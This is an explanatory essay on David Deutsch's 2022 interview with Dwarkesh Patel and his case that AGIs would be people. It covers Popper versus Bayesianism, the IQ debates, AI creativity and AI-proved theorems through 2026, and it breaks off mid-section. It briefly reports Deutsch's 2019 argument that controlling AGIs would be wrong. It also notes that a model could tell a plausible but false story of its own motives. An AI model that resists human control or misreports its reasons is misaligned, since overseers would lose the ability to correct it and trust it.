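# David Deutsch's 2022 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: why he expects AGIs to be people and not a special threat

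## What was said in the interview, and what ideas does it rest on?

David Deutsch is a physicist at the University of Oxford who helped found quantum computing with a 1985 paper that gave the first full treatment of a universal quantum computer. He has also developed a theory of knowledge, mostly in two books for general readers, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997) and *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He bases an unusual view of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on that theory. By AGI he means a program that can create explanations as humans do. He holds that an AGI would be a person and could not think anything that a human couldn't.

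Deutsch defended part of this view in an interview with podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. The 84-minute episode, Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch* (2022), came out on 31 January 2022. Patel had already criticized Deutsch's ideas about AI in an essay published on 17 January, "Contra David Deutsch on AI". In *Essays*, the list of his writing, Patel sums up his objection by saying that Deutsch's theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid".

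### What the two men discussed

Only about a quarter of the conversation concerns AI or large-scale risk. In *David Deutsch*, Patel opened by asking why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans, and Deutsch immediately changed "AIs" to "AGIs". His answer took six minutes and rested on the claim that a human brain, given extra memory and speed, can run any program that another computer can. They then argued at length about IQ, twins and cats. Half an hour in, Patel turned to narrow AI, meaning programs with one fixed goal, and Deutsch replied that no such program could have the new ideas that create most economic value. The remaining topics include virtual reality, the American constitution, the slowdown in science and what Deutsch means by "fun".

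In the exchange on dangerous research, Patel asked whether a believer in open-ended science would ever stop gain-of-function experiments, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it. Deutsch first said no. He would rather have researchers learn to secure their laboratories before going further, which he called a problem of scheduling. When Patel pressed him on a halt until laboratories met some standard, Deutsch agreed that this would be reasonable in principle, though he distrusted any single criterion for all laboratories. Patel did not ask whether the same reasoning would apply to AI.

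Deutsch then said the economist Tyler Cowen had told him that civilisation might last only another 700 years, because destroying things is so much easier than building them. Deutsch answered that people have grown steadily safer. Plagues once killed a third or a half of the population, and a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out early humans, whereas now it would mean higher taxes. He did not rule out self-destruction, but he rejected the philosopher Nick Bostrom's image of each new technology as a ball drawn from an urn, where one black ball ends everything. Deutsch thinks every white ball drawn reduces the number of black ones. He gave the reasoning more fully to the podcaster Joe Walker, who records him saying in *Against Bayesianism* that fundamental knowledge protects against dangers nobody has yet thought of, and that no civilisation has ever perished from too much science. The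 second point is weak evidence, since earlier civilisations had no nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

Late in the episode, Patel asked why making an AGI by simulated evolution would have to involve suffering, if the experimenters could stop the simulation as soon as a person appeared. Deutsch thinks there would be no clear point at which to stop. He conjectures that human creativity first served only to copy memes, the ideas and habits that pass from one generation to the next, and that the people who had it were already suffering because they had no mental resources left for anything else. A simulation that repeated this history would contain many such people, and he called it the greatest crime in history.

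Neither man raises alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, or discusses an AGI that turns on its makers. The closest they come is when Deutsch mentions a paperclip, but he means an invention that could make somebody rich, not the stock example in writing on AI risk of a machine that pursues a goal until it has consumed the planet. His case against controlling AGIs comes mainly from a 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, which argues that AGIs would be people and that enslaving them would be both wrong and dangerous. Anyone who cites the interview for his opinion on alignment is inferring that opinion.

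### Explanations, and who can make them

These ideas rest on the philosophy of Karl Popper. Deutsch encountered Popper's work as a student at Cambridge, after writing an essay on how to do induction properly. Induction is the supposed inference from repeated observations to a general rule, such as concluding that the sun will always rise because it has risen every day so far. Deutsch's tutor, a historian, remarked that Popper had already refuted induction. Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, meaning that people guess and then look for what is wrong with their guesses.

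To explain the seasons, somebody might guess that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun. If that were true, the whole planet would be warm at the same time, but Australia is hot in December while Europe is cold. So somebody has to think of another explanation, which is that the Earth's axis is tilted and each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. A person had to imagine the tilt, because no table of temperatures contains it. The temperatures then served to rule out the first guess.

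Deutsch (2009), in *A new way to explain explanation*, argues that good explanations are hard to vary, and uses the tilt of the Earth's axis as an example. Without the tilt, the theory could not explain why the two hemispheres have opposite seasons or why the sun's height in the sky changes through the year. A story in which a god's moods bring the winter is easy to vary. The storyteller can swap the god or the mood without weakening the explanation, and can add a second god on learning that Australia's seasons are reversed.

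In a later, more technical paper, *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, Deutsch (2016) defines a scientific explanation as a statement of what exists in reality, how it behaves, and how that accounts for the thing being explained. An explanation is bad to the extent that it seems not to do this, conflicts with explanations that are otherwise good, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. Scientists reject most theories on these grounds without testing them.

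In *David Deutsch*, an online discussion of the 2009 talk, one commenter took "hard to vary" to mean only free of unnecessary detail. Another pointed out that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary detail but can still be made to fit any behaviour, so the two ideas differ. Deutsch offers no way of measuring the difference. When the physicist Sean Carroll asked him for a formal definition in *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, Deutsch said there cannot be one, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation. That may well be right, but it also means that his line between AI and AGI, which depends on the ability to create explanations, has no agreed test. In the 2019 essay he is content to suppose that we will know an AGI when we see one.

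His other terms follow from this one. He defines creativity as the ability to create new explanations. He gave the example of a campfire in *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the investor Naval (2023). Evolution has produced a beetle that squirts boiling water at its enemies, because squirting cold water helps a little and each increase in heat helps more. It has never produced an animal with an inborn ability to make campfires, because half a campfire is useless. A human can picture the finished fire and work towards it through steps that don't help by themselves.

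A universal explainer is a being that can, in principle, understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch regards this ability as all or nothing, although a being that has it may still be slow or short of memory. He calls any universal explainer a person, whatever its body is made of. Humans are people by this definition, and intelligent aliens and AGIs would be too.

Deutsch thinks AI is almost the opposite of AGI. Programmers fix a chess engine's goal in advance and improve the engine by increasingly narrowing its search to the moves likely to reach that goal. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide halfway through to play for the most interesting position, or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that the same narrowing that makes the engine strong prevents it from having such ideas.

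### The quarrel with Bayesianism

The most technical exchange of the interview concerns a rival theory of knowledge. (The posted transcript turns "Popperianism" into "Praetorianism" here, so its exact wording needs care.) Bayesians hold that a rational person gives each theory a credence, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses degree of belief, and that these numbers obey the rules of probability. New evidence changes them by Bayes' theorem:

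P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

Under Bayes' theorem, the new credence in a theory T is the old credence multiplied by how strongly one would expect the evidence E if T were true, divided by how strongly one expected E overall. Deutsch accepts the theorem. He told Carroll that a doctor who suspects dengue fever is right to ask where the patient has been travelling, because the doctor is then working with real frequencies in a finite population. But he objects to the idea that knowledge as a whole grows by raising credences.

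Patel raised a hard case for followers of Popper. According to the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens, and a different copy of the observer sees each one. Deutsch already considers this the only good explanation available. Suppose engineers run an AGI on a quantum computer and carry out an interference experiment of a kind Deutsch has proposed. The AGI measures a particle and, if many worlds is true, divides into copies that see different results. The engineers then undo the measurement, keep only a note that the AGI saw one definite result, and check whether the copies have recombined. If they have, many worlds is still the best explanation, as it was before, but its standing seems to have improved. A Bayesian can say that credence in it has gone up, and Patel asked what a follower of Popper can say instead.

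Deutsch answered that the experiment would add to the stock of arguments against rival theories, including some that nobody has thought of yet. It would also give him an argument against people who insist on experimental proof, whom his present arguments don't reach, because their view would fail by their own standard. This agrees with his 2016 paper, which holds that a result that fits a theory never supports it and can matter only by creating a problem for a rival theory. It is less clear whether this differs much in practice from having higher credence in the theory. A physicist with better arguments against every rival will presumably rely more on the surviving theory, and Deutsch offers no measure of how much more and doesn't think anyone needs one. When Carroll asked how else to divide research money between two candidate explanations of dark matter, Deutsch replied that funders should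 judge which experiment is likely to teach them most.

Deutsch has other reasons for refusing to speak of credence. *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* starts from the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun. If science tried to maximise a probability, and this theory had probability q, then "fusion does not power the sun" would have probability 1 − q, even though it explains nothing. Quantum theory and relativity also contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain the deepest physics anyone has. A Bayesian can accept most of this, because it shows that explanatory power differs from probability, and a person can use both. Someone who gives no credence to the two theories being exactly true can still give a great deal to their being approximately true wherever physicists have tested them.

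Deutsch puts more weight on a theorem that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. For any theory T and evidence E, T is logically equivalent to "T or E" and "T or not E" taken together. Once E is observed, the first statement is certain, and the credence of the second falls by (1 − P(E)) × (1 − P(T | E)), whatever credences one began with. Popper and Miller took the second statement to be the part of T that goes beyond the evidence, and concluded that evidence never supports that part. The algebra is correct, but there is a dispute over what the second statement represents. Somebody who learns that Australia is hot in December may reasonably become more confident that Chile is hot then too, and the probability calculus allows this. Popper and Miller would attribute the whole gain in confidence to what the prediction about Chile logically shares with the observation about Australia,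 while a Bayesian would consider it ordinary learning from experience.

A simpler objection bears most directly on AI. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch writes that Bayesian updating cannot generate new guesses and can only adjust or choose among those it already has. Suppose a person knows two explanations of the seasons, distance from the sun and the moods of a god, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The person then learns that Australia is hot in December. The chance of that was perhaps 1 in 100 if distance explains the seasons, and say 1 in 2 if a god's moods do, since a moody god might do anything. Updating leaves distance at about 0.02 and the god at about 0.98. The arithmetic is correct, but it cannot produce the real explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, because that was not on the list. The person could reserve some credence for "none of these", but that would only record that the list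 may be incomplete.

Bayesians reply that producing hypotheses and weighing them are separate tasks, and that a method for weighing hypotheses need not also produce them. Some also specify which hypotheses to consider. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal reasoner that considers every program able to generate the observations and gives shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry out the full procedure, and a program that reproduces the data need not be an explanation in Deutsch's sense, but the scheme shows that a theory of inference can include a source of hypotheses.

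Deutsch's own method has the same gap. It assumes that someone has already conjectured some theories and, in his words, "says nothing about how to do that". So the objection works against anyone who believes that thinking is only updating. It does not show that a machine cannot come up with new hypotheses by other means, and Deutsch has never claimed that it does. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he wrote that AGI must be possible because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks that building an AGI requires an understanding of how conjecture works, which we still lack.

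## Could an AGI have thoughts that no human could follow?

Deutsch argues that a human could understand anything an AGI could, given enough time and memory, and that humans could get both from whatever technology the AGI ran on.

Deutsch starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that a single computer, given enough time and memory, can run any program that any other computer can run. A laptop with enough added storage can do whatever a supercomputer does, only more slowly. In *Deutsch Files II*, he adds that Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace had more or less understood this in the 19th century. He told Patel that human brains are universal in the same way. One reason to think so is that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program by hand.

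If so, hardware can limit a thinker only in speed and memory. Deutsch's example was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. With 30 cities there are 29!/2 possible routes, or about 4.4 × 10³⁰. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods solve 30 cities easily, but the known ones also take too long when the list is long enough. Humans can understand the problem even when solving it would take too much computation.

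Deutsch then argued that people can always make up for a lack of speed or memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, humans can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

Deutsch also rejected the idea that some thoughts need a special kind of brain. The astronomer Martin Rees believes that aliens might grasp things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Other people say that an AGI could never feel love because love depends on human hardware. Deutsch answered both by arguing that a specialised part of the brain exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of it, so a device that computed the right signals could replace that part. Someone born without the part needed for love, he said, could feel love once fitted with the device. He concluded that humans and AGIs are capable of the same kinds of thought.

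### From running a program to understanding it

However, running a program is different from understanding an explanation. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing what any of the symbols mean. Somebody who worked through an AGI's program with pencil and paper might likewise produce the right answers without understanding them. The processor in a washing machine is also a universal computer, apart from its tiny memory, but it doesn't create explanations. So Deutsch's argument requires human minds to be universal, as well as the brains they run on.

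Deutsch told Patel that his case had a hardware half and a software half, but his software argument was mostly the point about specialised brain parts. He gave a better reason later, when Patel asked what could falsify his belief that all interesting problems are soluble. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because the belief is philosophical. He rejects any claim that something is beyond human understanding as a bad explanation. Someone who says that humans can never understand consciousness, without saying what stops them, could say the same about anything else. Deutsch compared such claims to a theory that a robot with a few minutes of prepared lines had just replaced Patel.

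Deutsch accepts proven limits, such as the fact that no method can settle every mathematical question. But he said that if a law of physics turned out to contain a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could still write the function down and study its properties.

This is a reasonable way to choose what to believe for now, but it relies on there being no good rival view. One fairly specific rival is that an explanation might have too many parts for a human to hold in mind at once. Deutsch would reply that the human only lacks memory, which technology can fix. That may be true, but his case then depends on how far people can extend their brains.

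### Literacy, twins and skull sizes

Patel questioned whether all people are universal explainers. He said that 21 to 24% of Americans fall into the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey and can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could have created the theory of quantum computing, and suggested that if they couldn't, the theory of universal explainers is wrong.

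Deutsch agreed that brain damage can leave someone unable to do these things. But if the figure is as high as 24%, he said, the cause is "definitely not hardware". It must be software, by which he means what people have learned and what they want to learn. His friend Brett Hall, who writes and broadcasts about Deutsch's ideas, would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Deutsch's relatives had no wish to learn a foreign language until they had to emigrate, and then they learned one quickly. He thinks that people who can't read a driving licence live in something like a different culture, and that they could learn quantum computing but would have to learn much of the surrounding culture first.

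Patel found it odd that people would choose both to do badly on tests and to take badly paid work, when a lack of ability would explain both. Deutsch replied that calling some jobs "cognitively demanding" already assumes the answer. In his example, a company with 5,000 doors could label each one in a different language, but it uses a single language that educated people know, and an observer could mistake that custom for a fact about brains.

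The survey is weak evidence for Patel's conclusion. It tested reading in English, and its lowest level included immigrants who were still learning the language, people who had left school early and people with poor eyesight. But Deutsch's inference is also weak. Hardware varies among healthy people, as height does, so a quarter of the population can fall below a given line without having damaged hardware.

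Deutsch doesn't think such variation matters, because he thinks people have memory to spare. He even guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, though he considers this highly immoral because it would put a person into deficient hardware. As evidence of spare capacity, he said that he wasn't using his knowledge of how to drive or play the piano while talking to Patel. This suggests that he has spare storage, but it doesn't show that he has spare speed or working memory.

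Patel next brought up identical twins who grow up in different families. He said that their IQ scores have a correlation of 0.8, about what one would get by testing the same person on two different days. Suppose each twin's score is the sum of a part S that the twins share and a part E that is peculiar to each. If the two E parts are unrelated, then

correlation = Var(S) / (Var(S) + Var(E))

where Var, the variance, measures how much something differs from person to person. A correlation of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in scores comes from whatever the twins share. That includes their genes, but also the womb and their looks, and perhaps similar adoptive homes.

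Patel also said that skull size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variance in IQ associated with skull size, about 9%. Someone whose skull is larger than about 84% of people's would be expected to score about 4.5 points above average. Patel acknowledged that such differences account for only part of the variation.

Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere, even between an actor's films and outbreaks of bird flu. This is a poor reply, because people find such coincidences, which disappear in new data, by searching thousands of pairs. But researchers have found a modest link between brain size and IQ in many separate groups of people.

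Deutsch also suggested that IQ might depend on something nobody has measured, such as how well parents treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. Some feature of the child, perhaps of its appearance, might affect how parents treat it. Identical twins would share that feature, so two sets of parents who had never met would treat them alike. Patel objected that parents would have to respond reliably to a trait that researchers have never identified. Deutsch replied that parents take in a huge amount of information about their children, most of it unconsciously.

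By Deutsch's own standard this is a bad explanation, because it is easy to vary. If a study found that treatment at the age of four made no difference, he could move the crucial year to six, or replace the parents with teachers. But he offered it only as a possibility, and he said that neither hardware nor software yet explains the twin results. Patel's theory will also be easy to vary until someone can say which features of the brain raise IQ and how they do it.

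When Patel asked whether "hardware" meant genetic influences, Deutsch said that software can be genetic too, present from the beginning but still able to change. So even if genes account for 80% of the variance in a trait, we can't infer from that how they act. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a country that refuses to send red-haired children to school. Illiteracy there would be highly heritable because red hair is, even though the children's brains would be normal.

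### Whether faster learners would refute the theory

Deutsch could lose this argument and still defend his view of AGI. If some people learn faster because they have better neurons, they differ in speed or memory, and he allows that computers can differ in these ways and still run all the same programs.

Patel had disagreed with Deutsch more firmly in his earlier essay, whose subtitle calls the universal explainers hypothesis incorrect. The podcast *The Theory of Anything*, which often discusses Popper, spent three episodes on the essay. In *Episode 53* the hosts describe it as a defence of IQ theory against fans of Deutsch who think that universality refutes it, and they ask how accurately either side portrays Deutsch. They compare Patel's view with Hall's belief that everyone has an equal capacity to learn and that people differ only in their interest in the knowledge society happens to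 value.

The hosts also ask whether an experiment would refute universality if it showed that some people gain knowledge faster than others. It wouldn't, just as a slow laptop doesn't refute Turing. It would refute Hall's claim that everyone has the same capacity, if the people compared were known to be equally interested and equally well prepared. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, a 2025 critique, attributes this stronger claim to Deutsch himself and accuses him of confusing what a mind can do in theory with how well it performs, as if all universal computers were equally capable. That is unfair to his opening answer, in which he set speed and memory aside, but fairer to his later remark that low literacy on such a scale can't be due to hardware.

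*Episode 54* also criticises Patel's own alternative, which the hosts call his "Hardware+Scaling" hypothesis, though they credit him with admitting that it has problems. Judging by the name, he thinks that better and bigger brains produce greater intelligence. The hosts then make the best case they can for Hall, before criticising him in *Episode 55*, where they ask why Popper limited his method of refutation to scientific theories that experiments can test, when Deutsch extends criticism to all ideas.

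That question matters here because universality in Deutsch's sense is hard to test. If someone fails to learn quantum computing, Deutsch can always say that the person lacked time, interest or the right background. Hall's version is easier to refute. A defender of Deutsch could add that humans are the first species on Earth to become universal explainers, so they may have only just crossed the threshold. An injury or a rare gene could then put a few people back below it. This would explain some severe disabilities without making universality a matter of degree, but it wouldn't explain why ordinary people learn at such different speeds.

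### Eighty-three years in a month

An AGI could be far ahead of humans in practice even if both can understand the same ideas. Suppose an AGI thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, and engineers need a month to adapt its hardware for human use. In that month the AGI does 1,000 months of thinking, or about 83 years. If the engineers needed ten years, it would do 10,000 years of thinking. Humans who then reached the same speed would stop falling further behind, but they would still have to catch up. Learning a result usually takes less time than discovering it, which would help, but the AGI would still be working and might by then be running on faster hardware.

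Extending a brain may also do less than Deutsch suggests. Computer engineers use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. If a person moves a share p of their thinking to a computer that is s times faster than the brain, and the rest stays where it was, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a person does 90% of their thinking on a computer 1,000 times faster than their brain, they think only about 10 times faster overall, because the other 10% still runs at the brain's speed. Even with 99.9% on the computer, they think only about 500 times faster. To match the AGI, a person would have to replace the whole brain instead of adding to it. Deutsch's argument about specialised brain parts implies that this is possible in principle, and he might not mind, since he counts both humans and AGIs as people. But most people who hear that humans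 could keep up with AGIs probably imagine something less drastic.

Patel raised the weak point right after Deutsch's first answer, saying he doubted whether brains could be "arbitrarily and easily expanded". He suggested they come back to it, but they never did. In a 2025 essay on automated firms, Patel argued that people overlook the advantages AIs will have as a group, which come from being copied and merged rather than from raw IQ. That argument would hold even if every AI had the same range as a human.

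### Intelligence as a continuous scale

Some researchers see no special threshold at the human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for Google's DeepMind Institute, starts from "the continuum of general intelligence" and considers how AI might move along it from AGI to superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller argument. It uses "AGI" for a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks, whether or not the system creates explanations in Deutsch's sense, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything.

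They base the scale on a measure by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the paper's authors. It scores an agent π, which can be any system that acts, by its performance on every task that a computer could set:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on task μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Suppose there are only three tasks, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that gets full marks on the first, half marks on the second and nothing on the third scores 0.625. If it improves to full marks on the second, it scores 0.75. Nobody can compute the full score, because the list of tasks is infinite and no program can find K for all of them. But the score still defines what it means for one system to be more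 intelligent than another, and the definition doesn't treat the human level as special.

This conflicts with Deutsch less than it seems to. The score measures how well an agent does, whereas Deutsch is asking which explanations it could ever reach, so two agents with the same range could have very different scores. The real disagreement is about goals. Deutsch would say that the Legg-Hutter scale measures the wrong thing, because every task in it has a fixed reward, and he thinks that pursuing a fixed goal is what makes a program an AI and not an AGI.

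Genewein and colleagues also consider an idea close to Deutsch's point about augmentation, that people can do more as their technology improves. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence at any task by first building one and then using it. They think this defeats the purpose of the comparison, so they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would have to beat these experts reliably, and perhaps work ten times faster. Deutsch would let the humans use everything the machine has. Neither comparison is wrong, but only the one with fixed technology shows how far ahead a machine would be when it first appeared.

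The authors expect the gap to grow as computers improve. Humans will benefit from faster machines too, but AIs will benefit more, because their own thinking speeds up. AIs can also copy themselves along with everything they have learned.

The argument in *From AGI to ASI* that is hardest for Deutsch to answer comes from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence. He thinks human concepts take the form they do because people talk and listen slowly compared with how much their brains process, so they have to compress the world into simple models that they can share. A machine that exchanges data much faster may not need such models, or may form far more detailed ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human concepts, at least to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough. If Lawrence is right, an AGI might think in concepts too detailed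 for any unaided human to hold in mind, though Deutsch would again answer that humans could do so with more memory.

People may also fail to follow a machine's thoughts because there are too many of them. Genewein and colleagues say AI has already written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch and proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The proof and many of the manuscripts are in a form that a program can check, so people can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why.

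## Can machine learning produce the creativity that Deutsch requires?

Deutsch thinks that existing programs cannot create explanations and that more training of the same kind will not enable them to. In the interview, Patel first tested this idea using a cat as an example.

### The cat and the door handle

In Patel's example, a cat wants to get through a closed door. It climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, although it has never seen a cat or a person open a door that way. Patel thought this looked like conjecture and test, since the cat guesses that its weight will turn the handle and then sees whether the door opens. If so, cats have a limited form of creativity, and creativity isn't all or nothing.

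Deutsch answered that the cat could be following an inherited program. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest avoids every tree, even though no wolf has met that pattern of trees before. Its genes give it a program that turns what it sees into suitable behaviour, rather than specific instructions to turn left or right. Patel found it hard to imagine how the ancestors of cats could have learned that jumping on a metal rod moves a wooden plank. Deutsch suggested that they had lived in undergrowth, where an animal without sophisticated ways of getting free would starve.

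He contrasted this with people around a campfire telling a frightening story about a wolf. A wolf can act out more complicated events than the story contains, but it can't tell the story. Deutsch regards storytelling as the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

He also said that the wolf isn't creative because its program would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. That can't be the difference, because Deutsch's 2019 essay allows that an AGI could be a deterministic program, which would also repeat itself in identical circumstances. His argument about where the knowledge came from is stronger. Evolution had already put the wolf's skill into its genes, whereas nobody's genes contain the campfire story. It is hard to tell where the cat's knowledge came from by watching it, because a flexible inherited skill and a new guess could produce the same jump.

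The storytelling example became less convincing ten months after the interview, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which tells stories on request. In *The Deutsch Files I*, Naval asked Deutsch about ChatGPT when GPT-4 was the newest version Deutsch had tried. Deutsch was using it many times a day and still saw no creativity in it. He guessed that, given a first sentence by Darwin, it would write a page of good English that added nothing to the sentence. He had also asked it for a picture of Socrates with a young Plato who had a wrestler's build. It drew Plato topless, and further instructions didn't get it to draw him clothed. So a program that tells a story doesn't satisfy Deutsch unless the story contains something new.

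### A trillion dollars and a smartphone

Patel next imagined a neural network that learns from financial history and makes its owner a trillion dollars. Deutsch said the valuable thing would be the owner's idea of how to look for trades nobody else had noticed. Patel thought this might be true of the chess engines of the 1990s, which relied on knowledge that experts had written into them. But DeepMind's AlphaZero began as an almost blank network and learned by playing against itself. If a network like that found the right trades, Patel argued, then surely the network had worked them out.

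Deutsch accepted this for chess but not for the economy. Clever trading, he said, only captures value that other people have created. Most value comes from new knowledge, such as the idea that a smartphone would be good to have when most people expect it to fail. He said, "An AGI could have that idea, but no AI could."

This doesn't really answer Patel, who had asked whether a narrow program could give its owner great power. A trillion dollars buys the same things whether its owner created the value or skimmed it. Deutsch is also too quick to credit the human, since AlphaZero's makers knew how to make it learn without knowing what it would learn. His smartphone example is better, because no table of share prices contains a product that nobody has thought of. But a modern language model learns from a large part of what people have written, so it is less obvious what it could never propose.

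### Why Deutsch thinks a fixed goal is the obstacle

He draws the line there because chess engines become strong by narrowing their search. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead, counting both sides, means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁵. An engine that follows only the three most promising moves at each turn considers 3¹⁰, or 59,049. In the 2019 essay, Deutsch credits this kind of narrowing with every improvement since Turing's 1948 design. AlphaZero learned for itself which moves to ignore, but it was still searching for a win.

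A person trying to understand something has no such fixed target. Deutsch regards objectives as ideas that people invent and revise as they go, like any others. Engineers who set out to design a better telephone keypad may decide that the customer would be happier with a small computer and no keypad. If their employer scored them only on keypads, they would lose marks for the better idea. Deutsch concludes that programmers who want an AGI will have to give up defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it, which is how nearly all machine learning works.

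Deutsch's own account of human origins seems to contradict this argument. Natural selection also has a fixed criterion, the number of copies that genes leave behind, and it produced people who use contraception and spend their lives on number theory. Deutsch objects to evolving AGIs in a simulation because it would be immoral, not because it couldn't work. So a process with a fixed criterion can produce a mind that chooses its own goals. He could reply that training penalizes every departure from the goal more directly than evolution does. That may be right, but it is a claim about particular training methods, and only experiments can settle it.

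In *The Deutsch Files I*, Deutsch also argued to Naval that nobody can define creativity, because a programmer could turn any definition into a formal system, and the program would then be unable to leave that system. For example, a program limited to the standard rules of arithmetic could never produce Gödel's theorem, which shows that those rules can't prove some truths. But computers have checked formal proofs of Gödel's theorem since the 1980s, using systems with stronger rules. Deutsch also believes that the human brain runs a program, so following a program can't be what prevents creativity, and he needs a reason why training could never find the right program.

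### One missing idea

Deutsch thinks the right program will have to come from philosophy. In his 2012 essay "Creative Blocks", he wrote that AGI research had made no progress in six decades because researchers misunderstood how knowledge grows. He said nobody could begin to guess what an AGI has to do without Popper's theory of how it grows. But he thought the answer might be only one idea away, though it would have to be "one of the best ideas ever". He reasoned that humans can create explanations and apes can't, so the source of that ability must lie in the relatively few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA.

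A small genetic change could also, for example, simply make brain cells divide for longer, producing more of the same kind of brain tissue. The DNA argument therefore supports belief in scaling about as well as it supports Deutsch's view.

Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped popularise the term "AGI", published a reply the same year. He agreed that AGI was possible and that nobody had built one, but he blamed slow computers, a lack of money and the difficulty of combining many different components. Since then companies have spent vast sums on computing power, and their programs have improved greatly without any revival of interest in Popper. This supports Goertzel's view about hardware and money, although the leading systems rely more on one large network than on the mix of components he had in mind. Deutsch can still say that none of them is an AGI, so it matters what he would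 accept as one.

### What would change his mind

Deutsch has named two things that would prove him wrong. He named the first after Naval suggested that chatbots might work out the general rules of arithmetic from examples. Deutsch compared the chatbots to students who practise for maths tests without learning any maths. He then said of the chatbots, "if they prove the Riemann conjecture, then I'm wrong", and predicted that they would not prove it "or anything like it".

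The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. It is an odd test for Deutsch to have chosen, because finding a proof is a search for a fixed goal, much like finding a checkmate. A program such as Lean can check every step of a proof and either accept or reject it. A program that never chose a goal of its own might find a proof if it could narrow the search well enough. Deutsch presumably thought that narrowing it enough would take ideas that only a thinker could have.

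His other test fits his theory better. On 24 September 2025 he spoke with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* reports that Altman asked him to imagine a future GPT-8 that had worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and could explain how it had done so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that we know people are general intelligences by telling their story.

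Windows Central objected that a program could solve quantum gravity and still be bad at many other things. That wouldn't trouble Deutsch, who thinks that anyone who can create explanations can in principle create any explanation. A more serious difficulty is that language models are good at producing plausible stories. A model could give an excellent account of why it chose to work on quantum gravity when an engineer had told it to. Applying the test would therefore require a record of what the engineers had asked for.

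### Three proofs from November 2026

Others shared Deutsch's doubts at the start of 2026. In February, Computational Complexity (2026), the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, quoted the mathematician Martin Hairer as saying that he had seen no plausible case of a language model having a genuinely new idea. The blog agreed but warned that this could change quickly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to 372 open problems, though Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) notes that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Three results from November show more clearly what people and machines each contributed.

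#### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed this problem in a paper of 2009. It concerns formulas that take a string of 0s and 1s and return a number between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the change in the result when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all strings. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

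Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only when x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. According to the conjecture, if such a formula is fairly simple and its value varies a lot, at least one bit must have a sizeable influence. If this is true, an ordinary computer can imitate a quantum one on most random inputs by repeatedly reading the most influential bit. Quantum computers would then not be able to answer yes-or-no questions of this kind by reading exponentially fewer bits.

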